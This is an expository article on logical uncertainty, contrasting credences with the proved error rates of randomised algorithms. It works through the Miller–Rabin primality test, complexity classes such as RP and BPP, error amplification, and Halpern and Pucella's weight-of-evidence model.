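# Answers with guaranteed error rates instead of credences: what a reasoner with limited computation can promise

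## What does it mean to answer with an error rate instead of a credence?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. It arises from limited computation, when a reasoner has every fact it needs but lacks the time to work through them. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, calls this deductive uncertainty and models it with fair bets. Theories of logical uncertainty generally assign a probability to each open statement. Computer scientists often instead run a procedure that answers yes or no, and prove a limit on how often it errs. The probability and the error limit are both numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

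Suppose a reasoner, human or mechanical, wants to know whether a certain 200-digit number N is prime and whether the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 7. Schoolbook methods would settle both questions, given enough time. Dividing N by every candidate up to its square root takes up to 10^100 divisions, and every known way of computing that digit of pi takes at least about as many steps. At a billion billion steps a second, a machine would need about 10^82 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

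Brute force is equally hopeless for both questions. But the reasoner can run a fast randomized test on N and report "yes, by a method that errs at most once in a million runs". It has no such test for the digit, so the best it can offer is "probability 0.1". Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematics blog, starts from this same digit and notes how odd the 0.1 is. Nothing about the digit is random, and no one has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi in the long run.

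A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language, such as arithmetic, that is true or false; "N is prime" is one. A *credence* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a reasoner believes a sentence. A class of questions is *decidable* if some procedure always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. Primality and the digits of pi are decidable, but the class of all sentences of arithmetic is not, a result from the 1930s. Computer scientists also ask whether a procedure runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. The length of N is 200, so a method whose running time grows as the cube of the length needs around eight million steps, while dividing N by every candidate takes far more.

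A credence is assigned to a single sentence, whereas an error rate describes a method and means little until we know which questions it covers. For example, a program that prints "prime" for every input has an error rate of zero on any prime N, even though it tests nothing. A useful bound must therefore hold for a whole class of questions, which here includes composite numbers (those with divisors other than 1 and themselves) as well as primes.

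Instead of answering yes or no, a reasoner can answer "don't know", which is called *abstention* and written "?". Suppose a method tests whether a 200-digit number N is composite by dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. It answers "composite" if any of them divides N exactly, and "?" otherwise. This method never errs. By a standard estimate, it settles about 92 per cent of all 200-digit numbers and abstains on the other 8 per cent, which include every prime. Anyone reporting the error rate of a method that may abstain should therefore also report how often it abstains, because the error rate is uninformative on its own. Abstaining takes no position, so it differs from a credence of 0.5, which commits the reasoner to accepting some bets and refusing others.

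### Why ordinary probability theory cannot supply the 0.1

The obvious source of a credence for the digit of pi is the probability calculus, and the calculus rules 0.1 out. Yuan gives a short set of conditions under which an assignment P of probabilities to sentences counts as coherent. Write ⊤ for a trivially true sentence:

- P(⊤) = 1.
- If A and B are logically equivalent, P(A) = P(B).
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

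Let the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, and let A be any sentence that follows from them. Given the axioms, A is equivalent to ⊤, so P(A) = 1. Substituting ⊤ for A in the third condition gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1, so any sentence that the axioms refute has probability 0. The digit at position 10^100 can be calculated, and the full calculation is a proof. Either "the digit is 7" or its negation therefore has a proof, even if nobody can ever write it out, and a coherent P must give the sentence probability 1 or 0. The same is true of "N is prime".

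This is the problem of *logical omniscience*. The theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. It still allows some mathematical doubt. By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, coherent probabilities over a theory correspond exactly to probability distributions over its models, the structures in which its axioms hold. Models of the usual axioms of arithmetic agree about every provable sentence but may disagree about sentences the axioms neither prove nor disprove, such as the one that expresses the consistency of those axioms. Oddly, a coherent reasoner may therefore have a credence of 0.7 in the consistency of arithmetic but not a credence of 0.1 in a digit, whose value the axioms settle.

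Bloom and Demski argue in *Logical Uncertainty* that ignoring the rule and using 0.1 anyway ends in absurdity. A reasoner might give probability 0.5 to each parity of the same distant digit. One of the two is false, and a false mathematical sentence entails everything, including that the reasoner will win a billion dollars. Half the reasoner's credence is then on a case in which it wins a billion dollars, so a bet on the digit looks worth half a billion. The argument seems too quick, because the reasoner must derive a contradiction from the false parity before it can derive the billion-dollar win, and the only known way to do that is to compute the digit. Still, the argument shows that a theory of logical uncertainty needs an account of which consequences a limited reasoner must respect and which it may miss.

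The difficulty also arises outside pure mathematics. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) traced a puzzle about scientific evidence to it. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. If the drift was already certain, learning of it could not raise anyone's confidence in the theory. On Garber's account, Einstein learned a logical fact, that the theory entails the drift. A logically omniscient reasoner could never learn this, because it would see everything a theory entails as soon as it considered the theory. Garber also thought the requirement of logical omniscience was absurd in itself. He wrote that not knowing the least prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library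 of Congress holds.

Philosophers and statisticians have tried several repairs. The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through calculation alone and called them dynamic. In his example, a chess player who looks further ahead changes its estimate of winning although the board has not changed. Garber examined a model of this type, under the name "evolving probability", and found that it gives little guidance. Suppose one learns that a hypothesis h entails e. P(h and e) must now equal P(h), so one must raise the first, lower the second, or change both, and the model does not specify which. Depending on the choice, the hypothesis becomes more credible, less credible or neither.

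Ian Hacking, in 1967, loosened the requirement itself. In his version a reasoner owes full belief only to the logical truths it knows to be such, and whatever it cannot yet exclude counts as possible for it. Garber worked this thought out formally. His reasoner uses a small language made for the problem at hand, in which "h entails e" is an atomic sentence, a unit whose inner structure the probabilities do not register. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of marking the atomic sentences true or false, and in some of those states "h entails e" is false even if it is in fact a theorem. To keep the word "entails" from losing its meaning altogether, Garber added one constraint:

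P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

The reasoner gives zero credence to the case where A holds, A entails B, and B fails. Some probability function provably meets this constraint and still gives every such entailment sentence a value strictly between 0 and 1, apart from a trivial exception. A reasoner can therefore be uncertain about logic and still be coherent, but coherence no longer constrains the credences much. If "the digit is 7" is treated as an atomic sentence, credences of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.0003 are all equally acceptable.

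Gaifman later offered his own repair in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He required a reasoner to respect only the deductions within its limited capacity, and sketched a way to give non-trivial probabilities to sentences of pure arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is more ambitious. It presents a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and keeps revising those probabilities.

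None of these repairs turns a credence into a guarantee about errors. MacFie makes the related point that an element of subjectivity would remain in "semi-rigorous proofs", the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's name for arguments that would establish a theorem only with high probability. Two competent mathematicians can have different credences in the same conjecture without either having made a mistake, but if they disagree about a proved error bound, one of them has misread the proof.

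### A rate over what?

The statement "This method is wrong at most one per cent of the time" is incomplete until we specify what varies from one "time" to the next. There are three common answers, and most confusions about error rates come from swapping one for another.

An error rate can be a probability over the algorithm's own coin tosses. *Probability in Computer Science* (Solomon, 2026), a set of lecture slides, defines a randomised algorithm as one with a source of randomness in its implementation, and describes a hypothetical list in which every attempt to insert an item fails half the time. The 50 per cent failure rate applies to each attempt, whatever the item. A *worst-case guarantee* has the same form. Let A(x, r) be the answer that algorithm A gives to question x when its coin tosses come out as r. The guarantee is that for every x in the class, the probability over r that A(x,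 r) is wrong is at most ε. N is the same number in every run, whether prime or composite, and only the coin tosses change. "At most once in a million runs" is shorthand for ε = 0.000001, and a particular million runs might contain no errors or two. Because the bound covers every x, an adversary who chooses the number cannot push the error probability above ε, provided the adversary cannot see the coin tosses in advance.

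The probability can also come from the choice of question. An *average-case guarantee* says that if someone draws the question x from a stated probability distribution D, the answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The method itself need not use any randomness. For example, a primality test that answers "composite" to everything is right more than 99.7 per cent of the time on a random 200-digit number. This is because about one number in ln N is prime near a large number N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and ln N is about 460 for 200 digits. But the test is wrong on every prime, however many times it is run, so anyone who knows how it works can make it fail by giving it a prime.

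The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's lecture slides for *Probability & Computing* make the same contrast for speed instead of correctness. Searching a network from both ends at once is asymptotically no faster than ordinary search in the worst case, but it is far faster on many real networks. An average-case analysis can explain this speed by choosing a distribution that favours realistic inputs. The explanation then depends on whether the inputs one actually meets resemble that distribution.

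The figure of 1 in 460 also shows how credences and error rates get confused. Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable credence that a large N is prime, before anyone has tried dividing it. The same number is the error rate of the lazy test over random questions. The credence is a degree of belief about this N, while the error rate is a frequency across many numbers, and they coincide because the reasoner treats N as a random draw. For the digit of pi, a method that always answers "not 7" is presumably wrong at about a tenth of all positions, but that is a well-supported guess rather than an error bound, because the long-run frequencies of pi's digits are unproved.

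Finally, the error rate may be measured over a sequence of questions, past and future, in whatever order they come. A *long-run guarantee* limits the share of wrong answers among the first T answers as T grows, without assuming that the questions were drawn at random. It doesn't rule out long stretches of wrong answers. A method that gets its first hundred questions wrong and all later ones right has an error share of one per cent by question ten thousand. To achieve such a guarantee by learning from experience, the reasoner must find out at least some of the right answers.

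The three guarantees differ in what happens when the same question is asked again. Under a worst-case guarantee over coins, running the method again gives another chance of the right answer. A deterministic method with an average-case guarantee will repeat any mistake every time. Under a long-run guarantee, the repeated question counts as one more item in the sequence, and the guarantee doesn't cover that item individually.

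### Primality as a test case

Randomised primality tests ought to be the easiest case for any theory of logical uncertainty. Primality is decidable, so the answer can in principle be checked, and the reasoner's ignorance is purely computational. The tests also have a proved error bound, unlike a mathematician's hunch about an open conjecture. They are well known, and Gaifman's bibliography lists the ones that Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen published in 1977 and Michael Rabin in 1980. Until 2002 nobody had proved that a deterministic method could settle primality in polynomial time, so for about a quarter of a century a reasoner with little time had good reason to use a randomised test.

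Yet the theories don't clearly determine what such a reasoner should believe after a test. On the ordinary coherent account, the credence in "N is prime" was already 0 or 1 before the test, so no result can change it. Garber's small languages do better, since "N is prime" and "N passed the test" can both be atomic sentences and the reasoner can update one on the other. But the updated credence then depends on an initial credence that coherence leaves open. Logical induction, as Yuan describes it, learns from a process that gradually produces proofs, and a passed test is not a proof. One could give the system deterministic copies of the tests, with pseudo-random numbers in place of the coin flips, but the original error bound is a probability over random coin flips, which these copies don't use.

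In an early framework from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, agents explicitly knew whatever their deterministic algorithms could compute. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends this to algorithms that toss coins and are sometimes wrong. It describes the information in an algorithm's answer as evidence for the sentence the algorithm was asked about, which leaves open how strongly anyone should believe that sentence after seeing the answer.

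## How does a randomised algorithm guarantee its error rate?

For a worst-case guarantee, a theorem limits the share of the algorithm's possible coin-toss outcomes that lead to a wrong answer, whatever the question. If the coins are fair, that share is the error probability.

The Miller–Rabin primality test is the standard example. In 1976, Gary Miller used its central check in a deterministic method that relied on an unproved hypothesis about prime numbers. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, dropped the hypothesis, chose the numbers used in the check at random, and proved an error bound.

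### One round of the Miller–Rabin test

The test works with remainders. "Modulo n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts, so n − 1 and −1 are the same thing modulo n. One round on an odd number n greater than 1 goes as follows:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2^k · m, with m odd.
2. Pick a number x at random from 1 to n − 1. This is the *base*.
3. Compute x^m modulo n, then square k − 1 times, keeping only the remainder each time. The result is a list of k numbers: x^m, x^(2m), x^(4m) and so on.
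4. If the list starts with 1 or contains −1 anywhere, answer "prime". Otherwise answer "composite".

A prime always passes the test. If n is prime, x^(n−1) is 1 modulo n by Fermat's little theorem, so the square of the last entry in the list is 1. The only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1, because y² = 1 means that n divides (y − 1)(y + 1), and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. The last entry is therefore 1 or −1. If it is 1, the entry before it is also a square root of 1, and the same argument applies back through the list. So either −1 appears somewhere or every entry is 1, including the first, and n passes in both cases. A number that fails the test is therefore certainly composite, although the test need not find any of its factors.

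For n = 65, n − 1 = 64 = 2^6 · 1, so the list is x, x², x⁴, x⁸, x¹⁶, x³². Narayanan, in *Improving the Speed and Accuracy of the Miller-Rabin Primality Test*, works through bases 2 and 8. Base 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 61, 16, 61, which neither starts with 1 nor contains 64, so the test answers "composite". Base 8 gives 64 at the second step, so the test wrongly answers "prime". Base 14 gives 14, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which satisfies Fermat's theorem. But 14 is then a square root of 1 other than 1 and −1, which cannot exist modulo a prime, so the test answers "composite".

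Of the 64 possible bases, only 1, 8, 18, 47, 57 and 64 make 65 look prime. The bases 1 and n − 1 mislead the test about every odd composite n, and the other four are the numbers whose square is −1 modulo 65. Schoof (2010), in *Rabin-Miller*, proves an exact formula for the number of misleading bases:

(1 + (2^(µd) − 1)/(2^d − 1)) × the product of gcd(m, p − 1) over the primes p that divide n.

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, d is the number of different primes dividing n, and 2^µ is the largest power of 2 that divides p − 1 for every such prime p. For n = 65, d and µ are both 2 and each gcd is 1, so the formula gives 1 + 15/3 = 6.

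One round therefore errs on 65 with probability 6/64, or about 9 per cent. Five rounds with independent bases all err with probability (6/64)^5, or about 7 in a million. Rabin's general bound of a quarter per round gives 4^−5, or about 977 in a million, which overstates the error probability here by a factor of more than a hundred. But calculating the sharper figure requires the prime factors of n, and anyone who has those already knows that n is composite.

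### Why at most a quarter of the bases can mislead

Without the square-root check in step 4, the algorithm would be Fermat's test, which answers "prime" whenever x^(n−1) is 1 modulo n. Some composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass Fermat's test for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17. *Primality Testing* (Valiant and Wootters, 2026) shows that any other composite fails the test for at least half of the bases, but there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers, so Fermat's test has no useful worst-case guarantee. One example from Rabin's paper is 2,000,436,751 = 487 · 1,531 · 2,683. Fermat's test wrongly answers "prime" for about 99.7 per cent of bases, and the Miller–Rabin test does so for 24.9 per cent. The second figure is so close to a quarter that the Miller–Rabin test's error bound of a quarter can hardly be lowered.

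Schoof (2008), in *Four primality testing algorithms*, gives a short proof of the bound. A base that shares a factor with n always shows that n is composite, because no power of that base can be 1 or −1 modulo n, so the proof only has to consider the other bases. Suppose first that n is a product of t different odd primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, picking one of these bases at random is equivalent to independently picking a random non-zero remainder for each prime factor.

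Schoof then identifies an exponent e = m · 2^(µ−1), which depends only on n, such that every misleading base satisfies x^e = 1 or x^e = −1 modulo n. Modulo any single prime factor, at most half of the remainders give x^e = 1, and equally many give −1. But a misleading base must give either 1 modulo all t prime factors or −1 modulo all of them. Each case has probability at most 2^−t, so a random base is misleading with probability at most 2^(1−t). For three or more prime factors, this is at most a quarter.

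With two prime factors p and q, the argument so far shows only that the proportion of misleading bases is at most a half. The share of remainders with x^e = 1 is always one divided by an even whole number. Schoof shows that the shares for p and q can't both be a half, because p − 1 would then equal q − 1, which is impossible for different primes. One share is therefore at most a quarter, and the total is at most 2 · ½ · ¼ = ¼. Repeated prime factors reduce the proportion further. The bound is reached at n = 9, where 2 of the 8 bases mislead.

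For 65, the exponent e is 2. Eight bases satisfy x² = 1 or x² = −1 modulo 65: the six misleading ones, 14 and 51. Base 14 shows that 65 is composite because it is −1 modulo 5 but +1 modulo 13.

### Errors on one side, on both sides or on neither

The Miller–Rabin test can be wrong when it answers "prime", but never when it answers "composite". Complexity theorists sort randomised algorithms by which answers can be wrong. The table gives the four main classes of yes-or-no questions. It follows Brent's *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* (2010), except that it describes ZPP in terms of algorithms that may abstain. In every case the algorithm must run in polynomial time and meet the condition on every question in the class.

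| Class | If the true answer is yes | If the true answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| RP | "yes" with probability at least 1/2 | always "no" |
| co-RP | always "yes" | "no" with probability at least 1/2 |
| ZPP | "yes" or "?", with "?" at most half the time | "no" or "?", with "?" at most half the time |
| BPP | "yes" with probability at least 3/4 | "no" with probability at least 3/4 |

"Is n prime?" is in co-RP by Rabin's theorem, and "is n composite?" is in RP.

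*Polynomial identity testing*, another co-RP question, is deciding whether two formulas define the same polynomial. Multiplying out both formulas would answer it, but a product of 100 brackets with two variables in each expands to 2^100 terms. The randomised test substitutes random numbers for the variables and compares the two values. It can be wrong only when the values agree and it answers "identical", because different values prove that the polynomials differ.

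The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* bounds the probability that the test wrongly accepts two different polynomials as equal. Let f be the difference between the two polynomials, and suppose that f is not zero and has degree d. If the test picks each variable's value independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, then f evaluates to 0 with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of S. For degree 100 and whole-number values from 1 to 100 million, a single round errs with probability at most one in a million.

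With one variable, the lemma holds because a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, let k be the highest power of the last variable in f, and let g be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies this power. The degree of g is at most d − k, so by the lemma for fewer variables, g is 0 at the random values with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If g is not 0 there, f becomes a polynomial of degree k in the last variable alone, which has at most k roots. This adds at most k/|S| to the probability that f is 0, for a total of at most d/|S|.

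*The Power of Randomness* stresses that two polynomials are the same only if their coefficients match. In arithmetic modulo 2, x² − x is 0 at both available points, 0 and 1, but it is not the zero polynomial. The lemma guarantees nothing in this case, because its bound on the error probability, d/|S|, is 2/2 = 1.

The same lemma gives an RP algorithm for deciding whether n workers can each get a different one of n jobs, given a list of which worker can do which job. The lecture notes *Randomized algorithms* describe a test that fills an n-by-n table with a random number from 1 to 10n for each possible pairing and 0 elsewhere, and answers "yes" if the table's determinant is nonzero. The determinant is a polynomial of degree n in these numbers, with one term for each complete assignment. If no complete assignment exists, the determinant is always 0, so a "yes" is always right. If one exists,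 the determinant is still 0 with probability at most n/(10n), or one in ten, and in that case the test wrongly answers "no".

ZPP algorithms never give a wrong answer, but they may abstain. A question belongs to ZPP exactly when it belongs to both RP and co-RP. The reasoner runs both algorithms and reports any answer that is certain to be right. If neither gives one, it answers "?". For primality, Leonard Adleman and Ming-Deh Huang published a test in 1987 that never calls a composite number prime, so its answer "prime" is certain. Combining it with Miller–Rabin, whose answer "composite" is certain, gives a test that is never wrong. For practical use, Brent recommends pairing Miller–Rabin with a method based on elliptic curves, which produces a proof of primality that others can check quickly, although nobody has proved a polynomial limit on that method's expected running time.

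In BPP either answer can be wrong. For example, a reasoner can use identity testing to decide whether exactly one of two pairs of formulas is identical. Suppose it tests both pairs and one test wrongly reports "identical". The reasoner then wrongly answers "no" if the other pair is identical, and wrongly answers "yes" if neither pair is. If each test errs with probability at most 1/8, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most 1/4.

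### What repetition buys

These definitions use cut-offs of 1/2 and 3/4, though some textbooks use 2/3. The choice hardly matters because repeating an algorithm with fresh coin tosses can lower its error probability, a technique called *amplification*.

When a test has one-sided error, one of its two answers is always right, so the reasoner repeats the test and stops if it gets that answer. A composite number passes k rounds of Miller–Rabin only if all k randomly chosen bases fail to reveal that it is composite, so the error probability is at most 4^−k. Ten rounds bring it below one in a million. For a 200-digit number, each round takes about a thousand multiplications of 200-digit numbers.

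When both answers can be wrong, no single run settles the question and the reasoner takes a majority vote. Suppose each run errs with probability at most 1/4, and let t be the number of runs. The expected number of wrong runs is at most t/4. For the majority to be wrong, at least t/2 runs must be wrong, which is t/4 more than expected in the worst case. Hoeffding's inequality bounds such deviations. For t independent yes-or-no outcomes, the number of "yes" outcomes exceeds its expected value by s or more with probability at most exp(−2s²/t). Substituting s = t/4 gives

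probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−t/8).

This bound falls to one in a million when t = 8 · ln(1,000,000), which is about 110.5, so 111 runs are enough. Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use but overestimates the error, and a direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that 79 runs are enough.

Majority voting also works for much weaker methods, but it needs more runs. A method that is right 51 per cent of the time on every question needs about 69,000 runs to reach the same target. Rao (2024) states the general theorem in *Error reduction, Schwartz-Zippel, Polynomial identity testing*. If a method's advantage over guessing is at least one divided by a fixed power of the question's length, a polynomial number of runs makes the error exponentially small. Repetition doesn't help a method that is right exactly half the time, because its answers carry no information.

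All these calculations multiply probabilities or apply Hoeffding's inequality, which both require independent runs. Running Miller–Rabin on 65 five times with base 8 gives the same wrong answer five times. The random choices must also be independent of the question. Davenport, in *Primality Testing Revisited*, a paper about the computer algebra system Axiom, cites a 29-digit composite that passes the test for every base in a certain fixed set. A program that always used those bases would get this number wrong on every run, though the number is not especially hard to test with random bases. Its prime factors are p and 3(p − 1) + 1 for a 15-digit prime p, the same pattern as 65 = 5 · 13, and Schoof's formula shows that it passes for one in eight random bases. With ten fresh random bases, it would pass about once in a billion runs.

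Anyone who wants to fool a test with known bases also has a good idea which composites to try. In an experiment Narayanan cites, 3,773 composites below 4 trillion passed a single round of the test in a widely used software library. Of these, 3,187 were products of two primes k + 1 and ak + 1 for some whole number a.

*Verification of the Miller–Rabin probabilistic primality test* (Hurd, 2003) reports a computer-checked proof of the error bound. Hurd proved that, for every composite n and every number of rounds t, the random bits s lead to the answer "composite" with probability at least 1 − 2^−t. (He formalised the easier bound of a half per round.) For each composite n, most choices of s therefore give the right answer, but it doesn't follow that any single choice does so for every n. The theorem also assumes that the bits are perfectly fair and independent, and whether a physical device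 provides such bits is an empirical question.

### Adding up errors, and what it costs to bring them down

A long argument may rest on many such answers. By the *union bound*, the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. Suppose a proof uses 1,000 lemmas, each stating that some large number is prime, and the reasoner accepts each after a test that errs with probability at most one in a million. The probability that the reasoner accepts any false lemma is then at most one in a thousand.

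The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. It holds even if the outcome of one test determines which number the reasoner tests next, provided each test uses fresh coin flips. But the sum must include every test the reasoner ran, not only those whose results ended up in the proof. For example, a reasoner who tests a million numbers and keeps the thousand that pass must add up the error probabilities of all million tests.

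To bring the risk for the whole proof back to one in a million, the reasoner needs an error of at most one in a billion per lemma. Miller–Rabin then needs 15 rounds instead of 10, since 4^−15 is just under one in a billion. Each thousandfold increase in the number of lemmas adds about five rounds per lemma. Majority voting with an error of 1/4 per run needs 166 runs per lemma instead of 111. In both cases the extra work per lemma grows with the logarithm of the number of lemmas.

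The extra rounds take little time in practice. Brent timed a round at 0.003 seconds for a 101-digit number on a 1 GHz machine, so checking 1,000 numbers of this size would take about 45 seconds instead of 30. He estimated that a version of the deterministic polynomial-time method of 2002 would take a year to check a single number on a similar machine.

At some point, though, extra rounds stop making the answer more reliable. Rabin remarked that after 30 rounds the bound is below one in a billion billion, which is small compared with the error rate of computers at the time. The bound covers only unlucky coin tosses. A programming error or a faulty chip can still produce a wrong answer, and a deterministic calculation that runs for a year is more exposed to such faults than a test that takes a fraction of a second.

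### Answers that are numbers

Some questions ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no. Suppose a logical formula has 200 variables, each of which can be true or false, and the reasoner wants to know what fraction of the 2^200 possible assignments make the formula true. There are too many assignments to check them all, but checking any one is easy. The reasoner can therefore draw assignments at random and report the fraction of them that make the formula true.

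The guarantee for such an estimate needs a margin ε and a permitted failure probability δ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality in both directions shows that a sample of size s misses the true fraction by ε or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−2ε²s). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives

s = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the reasoner needs 18,445 samples. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million raises this to 72,544. The number needed rises much faster as the margin shrinks, quadrupling each time the margin is halved. The formula doesn't include the total number of assignments, so 2,000 variables would need no more samples than 200, although each check would take longer.

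Sampling can also be combined with a test that sometimes errs. Rabin and Vaughan Pratt used the primality test to measure how often numbers of the form x² + 1 are prime, for numbers of up to about 60 digits, and their results agreed very well with a conjecture of Hardy and Littlewood. Such a study can give a wrong result if the sample is unrepresentative or if a composite passes the test. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these failures occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities.

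But the reasoner must be able to check each item it draws. It cannot estimate the share of 7s among the first 10^100 digits of pi this way, because the digits at nearly all the positions it would draw are too far out to compute. The margin of error also limits which questions an estimate can answer. If none of 72,544 random assignments makes the formula true, the reasoner can report that the fraction is below one per cent, with a failure probability of at most one in a million. But one per cent of 2^200 is more than 10^58 assignments, so the formula may have an enormous number of solutions, exactly one, or none.

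## What does the error rate tell us about the one sentence that was asked?

Suppose the 200-digit number N passes one round of the Miller–Rabin test. By Rabin's theorem, a composite number passes with probability at most a quarter. The theorem doesn't limit the probability that N is composite given that it passed, which can be much higher. For example, if only composites are tested, few will pass, but every number that passes will be composite.

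### Only the coins have a distribution

In *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, Halpern and Tuttle (1993) treat the choice of input as nonprobabilistic. Someone picks a number by an unspecified method, and the algorithm then tosses its coins. Each number has its own probability distribution over the coin tosses, and no single distribution covers both steps.

The claim "the test answers correctly with probability at least 3/4" is true in each of these distributions, so a reasoner can assert it without knowing anything about N. But within each distribution N is prime with probability 1 or 0, so the claim "N is prime with probability at least 3/4" is false whenever N is composite.

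Halpern and Tuttle also interpret an agent's probabilities as betting odds, and the right odds depend on what the opponent knows. After a fair coin has landed out of sight, even odds are reasonable against someone who hasn't seen it either, but not against someone who has. A person who made N by multiplying two 100-digit primes is like the opponent who has seen the coin, because they already know N's factors.

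### Evidence in place of a probability

Halpern and Pucella separate the number from the coin tosses in the same way. Each agent in their model has a *knowledge algorithm*, which takes a sentence and the agent's information and answers "Yes" (the agent knows it), "No" (the agent doesn't) or "?" (the algorithm can't tell). Each state of the model combines a state of the world with a full list of coin-toss outcomes. Together these determine the algorithm's answer, so "the algorithm answers Yes" is either true or false in each state. The model assigns probabilities only to the lists of outcomes.

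They considered giving every sentence a probability in each state of the world instead. But they had no clear way to get the probability of "A and B" from the separate probabilities of A and B. Multiplying them treats A and B as independent, which is absurd when B is "not A".

An algorithm is *(α, β)-reliable* for a sentence if it answers "Yes" with probability at least α when the sentence is true and at most β when it is false. This part of the theory covers only algorithms that never answer "?". Rabin's test is (1, 1/2)-reliable for "n is prime", using the easier bound of a half per round.

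The *weight of evidence* that a "Yes" lends to a sentence is then

P("Yes" if true) / (P("Yes" if true) + P("Yes" if false)).

For example, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and he tosses it once. If it lands heads, the weight for "double-headed" is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and the weight for "fair" is 1/3. If it lands tails, the weight for "double-headed" is 0 and the weight for "fair" is 1. The calculation doesn't depend on how Bob got the coin.

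Primality is more complicated because the probability of a wrong "Yes" varies from one composite to another. Halpern and Pucella therefore compute the range of possible weights and use its minimum and maximum. The weight of a "Yes" rises with the probability of a correct "Yes" and falls with the probability of a wrong one. The least favourable values of these probabilities are α and β, which give their main result that a "Yes" provides evidence of weight at least α/(α + β), as long as the agent doesn't already know that the sentence is false. A "No" leaves the sentence with a weight of at most (1 − α)/(2 − α − β).

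| Algorithm | Reliability | Weight after "Yes" | Weight after "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin's test, bound of 1/2 | (1, 1/2) | at least 2/3 | 0 |
| Rabin's test, bound of 1/4 | (1, 1/4) | at least 4/5 | 0 |
| Ten rounds, bound of 1/4 each | (1, 4^−10) | at least 0.999999 | 0 |
| Any RP algorithm | (1/2, 0) | 1 | at most 1/3 |
| Any BPP algorithm | (3/4, 1/4) | at least 3/4 | at most 1/4 |

The rows with a bound of 1/4 come from applying their formula to Rabin's sharper theorem. A weight of 1 amounts to proof, which is consistent with RP because a "Yes" in RP is never wrong.

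These weights lie between 0 and 1, and the weights for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so they look just like probabilities. Halpern and Pucella warn against reading them that way. To get a probability one also needs a *prior*, the probability given to the sentence before the test. If the prior is p and the weight is w, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability after the test:

posterior = wp / (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)).

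When the prior p is 1/2, the posterior equals the weight of evidence w. The weight of evidence is thus the credence of someone who began undecided, and someone who began with a different prior ends with a different credence. In Halpern and Pucella's example, a (.999, .001)-reliable algorithm answers "Yes" to a sentence with a prior of .01, and the posterior is above .9. With a prior of .001, the same answer raises the posterior only to .5, and with a prior of .0001, only to about .09.

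The weights for a sentence and its negation are guaranteed to sum to 1 only when both come from the same query. The agent could also ask the algorithm about "not A" separately, and the definition of a knowledge algorithm doesn't require the two replies to agree. Halpern and Pucella have to add the assumption that the algorithm answers "not A" by reversing its answer to A.

### Why the model needs impossible worlds

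Halpern and Pucella's derivation of the value 2/3 depends on first assuming that their agent Alice holds a number that, given her information, could be any number. "The number is prime" is then true in some of the states she considers possible and false in others, and the test helps her tell them apart.

Alice can normally read the number she is testing, so the only states left open to her are those containing that number. If the number is 65, it is composite in all of them, and the evidence for "composite" has weight 1 whatever the test result. The test is then pointless, because the model again makes Alice logically omniscient.

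They avoid this problem with an idea from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, the "impossible possible world", in which the usual laws of arithmetic fail. For each number n, Alice considers one world in which n is prime and, for each k above n/2, one world in which n is composite and exactly k bases reveal this. At most one of these worlds is consistent with arithmetic, but Alice doesn't know which. The restriction to k above n/2 represents her knowledge of the theorem about the test. A "Yes" now has weight at least 2/3 again, and a "No" has weight 0.

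This gives the right answer, though mainly because Halpern and Pucella chose the worlds to give it. Alice knows a fairly deep theorem about misleading bases, yet nothing in the model stops her from considering a world where a large number ending in 5 is prime. Halpern and Pucella say the set of worlds should change if Alice knows more about how many bases reveal a composite. But the model has no rule for which facts a limited reasoner ought to have noticed, and Garber's atomic sentences left the same gap.

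### What to believe about a random 200-digit number

If we know how someone picked the number, we may have a prior. About one in 460 of all 200-digit numbers is prime, and none of the even ones are, so an odd 200-digit number picked at random is prime with probability about 1/230.

Among 230,000 such numbers, about 1,000 are prime and 229,000 are composite. All 1,000 primes pass one round of Miller–Rabin. If we know only that each composite passes with probability at most 1/4, up to about 57,250 composites may pass as well. The probability that a number which passed is prime could then be as low as 1,000/58,250, or 1.7 per cent, even though the test's error bound is 25 per cent.

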